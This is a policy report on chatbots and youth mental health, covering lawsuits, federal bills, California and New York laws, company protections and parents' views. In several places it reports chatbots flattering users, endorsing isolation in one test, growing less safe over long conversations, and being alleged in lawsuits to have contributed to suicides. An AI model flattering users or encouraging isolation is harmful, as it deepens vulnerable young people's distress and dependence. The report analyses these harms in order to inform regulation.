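Some bereaved families have sued AI companies. OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits by November 2025, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science (JCOTS). A lawsuit reported in March 2026 alleges that Google's Gemini drove a man to suicide. These cases can't show how often chatbots contribute to a death, but supporters of restriction don't think lawmakers should wait to find out.

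JCOTS gives the same reason for acting early. It accepts that little research links particular design features to harm across the population. But lawmakers waited for better evidence about social media, and the commission thinks the companies' voluntary promises did little to prevent harm in the meantime.

The best-known federal proposal, the GUARD Act, would ban companion chatbots for anyone under 18 and require companies to check users' ages. A ban has a practical advantage over subtler rules because it doesn't depend on a chatbot detecting that a teenager is in trouble.

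However, it might miss most of the young people the memo describes. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* reports that 69% of young people who seek support from chatbots use general-purpose ones such as ChatGPT or Claude. A teenager who lost access to a companion chatbot could also switch to ChatGPT, as many former Ash users did.

### The case for keeping access

Many young people can't quickly get the help that a chatbot is supposed to lead them to. *Mental health chatbots for kids?* (Powell, 2026) cites a Massachusetts report in which young patients waited an average of four months for a first assessment, therapy or help with psychiatric medication. Rosemary Martoma, a pediatrics instructor at Harvard Medical School, told Powell there is "absolutely" a shortage of therapists for children. Friends and relatives don't always provide enough support either. In 2022, according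 to Figueroa, only about six in ten American teenagers said they always or usually got the social and emotional support they needed.

Without ChatGPT, the memo's participant who was estranged from their family and the man who felt empty one night and had nobody to talk to might have had no support at all. Ambrose (2026), who works at a technology policy think tank, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* for parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms, rather than cutting children off from useful tools.

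Ambrose says that age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans were ineffective for social media, while JCOTS says that voluntary commitments were ineffective. If both are right, lawmakers would need to regulate how companies design chatbots, as JCOTS recommends.

Keeping ChatGPT available does little for young people who lack support but don't use it. KRDO reports that in The Rithm Project's survey, 21% of young people from low-income households felt lonely often or all the time, compared with 6% of those from high-income households. The low-income group was also much less likely than others to use AI.

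### What the law covers so far

State legislatures have moved faster than Congress. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year, up from nearly 100 in the summer. Eleven appear to have become law before California and New York added theirs in the fall. An earlier edition of the tracker, by Gluck and Fryc (2026), lists 16 enacted chatbot laws, but five of those date from 2025, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026). JCOTS's August count of 16 bills signed this year therefore looks too high.

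For the young people in the memo, much depends on whether a law covers ChatGPT:

| Measure | Status | General-purpose chatbots? | Main rules for minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act (federal) | Passed a Senate committee | Not clearly covered by the ban, but covered by other rules | No companion chatbots; no sexual content or encouragement of suicide from any chatbot |
| KIDS Act (federal) | Passed the House in June 2026 | Apparently yes | Crisis resources; a break reminder after three hours |
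| California SB 243 | Signed in 2025 | Unclear | Suicide protocol; no sexual content; a break reminder every three hours |
| California SB 1119 | Signed in September 2026 | Probably | Time limits, parental controls, audits, and measures against emotional reliance |
| New York's first law | In force since November 2025 | Unclear | Crisis referral and regular reminders that the chatbot is not human, for users of all ages |
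| New York's second law | In force from January 1, 2027 | Yes | A ban on 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature |

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act unanimously, but by August Congress had not passed any chatbot law. The KIDS Act is part of a package that had overwhelming support in the House, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Several senators called the package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, and a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own.

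Several states have copied California's SB 243, so its gaps matter elsewhere. JCOTS reports that many advocacy groups withdrew their support after legislators added exemptions the industry wanted, including ones for smart speakers and video games. Critics think the long list of exemptions could let mainstream chatbots escape the law. McQue reports that technology companies are still trying to get key products exempted from state chatbot laws.

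The three-hour reminder would also miss most of the use the memo describes. A girl who spends 15 minutes with ChatGPT every night could come to depend on it and never see a reminder.

California's newer law, SB 1119, is stricter. According to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026), companion chatbots must by default limit children to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Parents can change these limits, or block access if the child is under 16. The law is named after Adam Raine, the 16-year-old who discussed self-harm with ChatGPT, so its supporters presumably meant it to cover general-purpose chatbots.

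The one-hour limit will mostly affect heavy users, since an hour is a long time to talk about one bad day. They may be the right group to limit, because ChatGPT seems to become less safe as a conversation goes on. But a distressed teenager could also reach the limit when they most need help, so a good design would connect them to a crisis line before the chat ended.

State and federal officials can also act without new chatbot laws. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test their chatbots for use as companions and how they limit harm to children. The list includes the makers of ChatGPT and Gemini, but not Anthropic, which makes Claude. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving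 adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

Chatbot laws may also face court challenges. JCOTS notes an unresolved debate over whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's replies as speech or a user's right to receive them. State attorneys general usually enforce these laws, but they often have too few staff for the consumer cases they already handle.

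### New York's twelve prohibitions

New York's new law is the clearest test of regulating the features that make chatbots comforting. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers any generative AI system that holds a conversation and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The exemptions for customer service and research tools apply only if the program can't respond on other topics.

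Several of the prohibitions concern things that the memo discusses:

| What a chatbot may not do with a minor | Related point in the memo |
|---|---|
| Suggest that it is human or has human emotions | The man who felt ChatGPT had been "there with you" |
| Present a reply as its personal opinion, even when asked | The woman who asked whether she was in the wrong |
| Flatter the user | The girl who complained that AI panders |
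| Use personal matters from an earlier session | The memo's own remark that remembering earlier conversations lets chatbots tailor their replies |
| Encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help | None, but nine of ten chatbots in Clark's test endorsed a month of isolation |

The man and the woman in this table were adults, so the law would not necessarily change their conversations. But a company may offer the banned features only to people whose age it has checked, and it can't just take a user's word. A 19-year-old in New York who skips the check should get the same restricted chatbot as a 15-year-old. Companies must offer more than one way to prove age, and they must delete the information afterwards.

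Two of the prohibitions could make a chatbot worse at noticing danger. One bans unprompted questions about a minor's emotions that go beyond a direct response. The other bans using what a minor said about their health more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. Suppose a boy tells ChatGPT on Monday that he has thought about suicide, and on Tuesday asks how to give away his game collection. A friend who remembered Monday's conversation would be alarmed, but a chatbot following the second prohibition might just explain how to sell or donate the games.

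New York's first law requires companion chatbots to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, and the second law leaves that duty in place. The attorney general could issue a rule making clear that a chatbot may ask about suicide or remember an earlier warning.

Governor Hochul said chatbots would no longer be allowed to "keep sensitive information" about a minor's health. The act restricts how a chatbot uses that information in later conversations, but it doesn't require companies to delete the chats. Teenagers who hear her description could believe their conversations are more private than they are.

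Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a girl says she passed her driving test, "Congratulations, you worked hard for that" might be flattery or just politeness. The state can seek up to $25,000 for each violation, so a cautious company may remove much of the warmth from its replies or exclude minors in New York altogether. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* quotes a May memo in which the Business Council of New York State said the bill "would effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools.

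Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called the bill the country's strongest on AI safety for children. His organization is not neutral, because it helped develop the bill, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduces bill*.

The act provides no money for counselors, helplines or youth programs. Hopelab and the Center warn about this situation, in which chatbots become less comforting but people become no easier to reach. New York could still fund these services separately.

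### What companies already do

Companies have chosen different ways to protect minors. OpenAI relies on parental controls, age prediction and alerts to parents about acute distress. Character.AI stopped letting people under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. Anthropic set a minimum age of 18 when it opened Claude to the public in 2023. Meta and Google allow teenagers to use their assistants, and can give the chatbots further instructions for conversations with young users.

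There is little independent evidence about how well these protections work. JCOTS found that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable safety testing and incident reporting. California's new law requires independent audits, which could help if the auditors test the apps teenagers use and publish what they find.

In SAFE-Teen, the best available test of a product change, chatbots were much less likely to fail to discourage emotional dependence when given a hidden instruction that the user was a teenager. This suggests that companies could do some of what Figueroa asks fairly easily. But the instruction did not improve the chatbots' responses to indirect signs of suicide risk, and a law that requires crisis referrals can't help a teenager if the chatbot doesn't detect the crisis.

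Parental controls have a different weakness, because they depend on parents knowing that their teenager uses a chatbot. Figueroa notes that 64% of teenagers say they use chatbots, while only 51% of parents believe their teenager does. RAND also found that few young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice tell a trusted adult. Teenagers who have a lot to hide may be especially unlikely to link their account to a parent's.

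JCOTS therefore recommends putting the strictest settings on minors' accounts from the start and letting parents loosen them. A 14-year-old whose parents have never heard of the controls would still have some protection. The commission also suggests that every chatbot show users how much time they have spent on it, make it easy to leave a conversation, and flatter less by default. These three changes would also apply to adults, which matters because most of the people quoted in the memo are 18 or older.

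Companies could also make it easier to move from a chatbot to a person. The Jed Foundation's *AI can be a bridge to care* argues that companies now have an incentive to keep users engaged instead of connecting them with people who can help. A chatbot could ask a boy whether there is anyone he would feel comfortable confiding in and offer to help him write the first message, instead of ending every reply with a phone number, which would soon become easy to ignore.

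### What parents think, and what they could ask

Martoma and colleagues surveyed 572 American parents of children aged 5 to 17 in November 2025 and found that 76% were "not too comfortable" or "not comfortable at all" with AI-powered treatment for their child. Parents who would accept it for themselves, or whose child had recently had behavioral therapy, were more comfortable. Whether parents used chatbots for everyday tasks made no difference.

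The survey was about treatment, so a parent who rejected the idea might not mind a child asking ChatGPT how to calm down before a game. Still, parents and young people seem to value different things, perhaps because parents are thinking of a replacement for a doctor and young people want someone to talk to right away. The parents cared most about accurate diagnosis, empathy, a medical professional's recommendation and privacy, and ranked scheduling and waiting times lower. The memo's participants often praised chatbots for answering immediately, and nobody quoted in it mentions a diagnosis.

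In The Rithm Project's survey, 61% of young people said their parents rarely or never talk to them about AI, and 53% said the same about teachers. Hopelab and the Center advise adults to listen to young people regularly. In practice, this means asking out of curiosity before making rules. A mother who learns that her son confides in ChatGPT could ask what it does well and what he wishes people did differently. If he says that it gives him steps to try while she only tells him not to worry, she can change how she responds.

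If parents start by taking away a teenager's phone, he will probably get better at hiding his chatbot use. Demanding to read his chats could have the same effect, especially if he turned to a chatbot because he finds it hard to trust people. No study has compared these approaches directly, so this advice is based on what young people say about judgment and secrecy.

Parents shouldn't assume that the chatbot is the main problem. Kamilla Bonnesen, who worked on the survey of nearly 40,000 Ontario students, says in the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress* that using AI for emotional support "might be a sign" that a young person needs more human support. If a child mentions suicide, an adult should get help immediately. In the United States, anyone can call or text 988 at any hour to reach a crisis counselor.

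Teachers could show students how chatbots go wrong. For example, a class could describe an invented quarrel between two friends to a chatbot, once from each friend's side, and compare the answers.

### A response to each of the six reasons

Adults and companies can respond to all six reasons, though the evidence for most of the responses is indirect:

| Reason | What people could do | What companies could change | Evidence |
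|---|---|---|---|
| Not wanting to burden others | Say when they have time to listen, and share the support of a struggling friend with others | Help the user decide whom to tell and how to begin | Helpers minded small favors less than askers expected; long or severe problems can be a real burden |
| No judgment, and no secrets used against them | Stay calm, and explain in advance what they could not keep secret | Keep minors' chats for less time and don't train on them by default | Listeners judged people's secrets less harshly than expected; the effect of privacy settings on confiding is unknown |
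| Feeling understood | Acknowledge the feeling before giving advice; introduce mentors with similar experiences | Express concern without claiming to share the experience | Teenagers who confided more had closer friendships later; models trained to sound warm made more errors |
| An answer at any hour | Agree on someone to call at night; fund crisis lines | Limit long sessions, and suggest telling someone in the morning | Many former Ash users sought no other support; the effect of time limits is unknown |
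| A neutral view of a conflict | Suggest a counselor or relative who is not on either side | Ask for the other person's view, and agree less readily | People who received critical replies apologized more often than those who received agreeable ones |
| Detailed, practical advice | Offer steps to try, or find someone who knows some | Suggest established exercises, and ask questions before giving a long list | Chatbots built for therapy reduced symptoms in trials, mostly of adults; the parents' side is untested |
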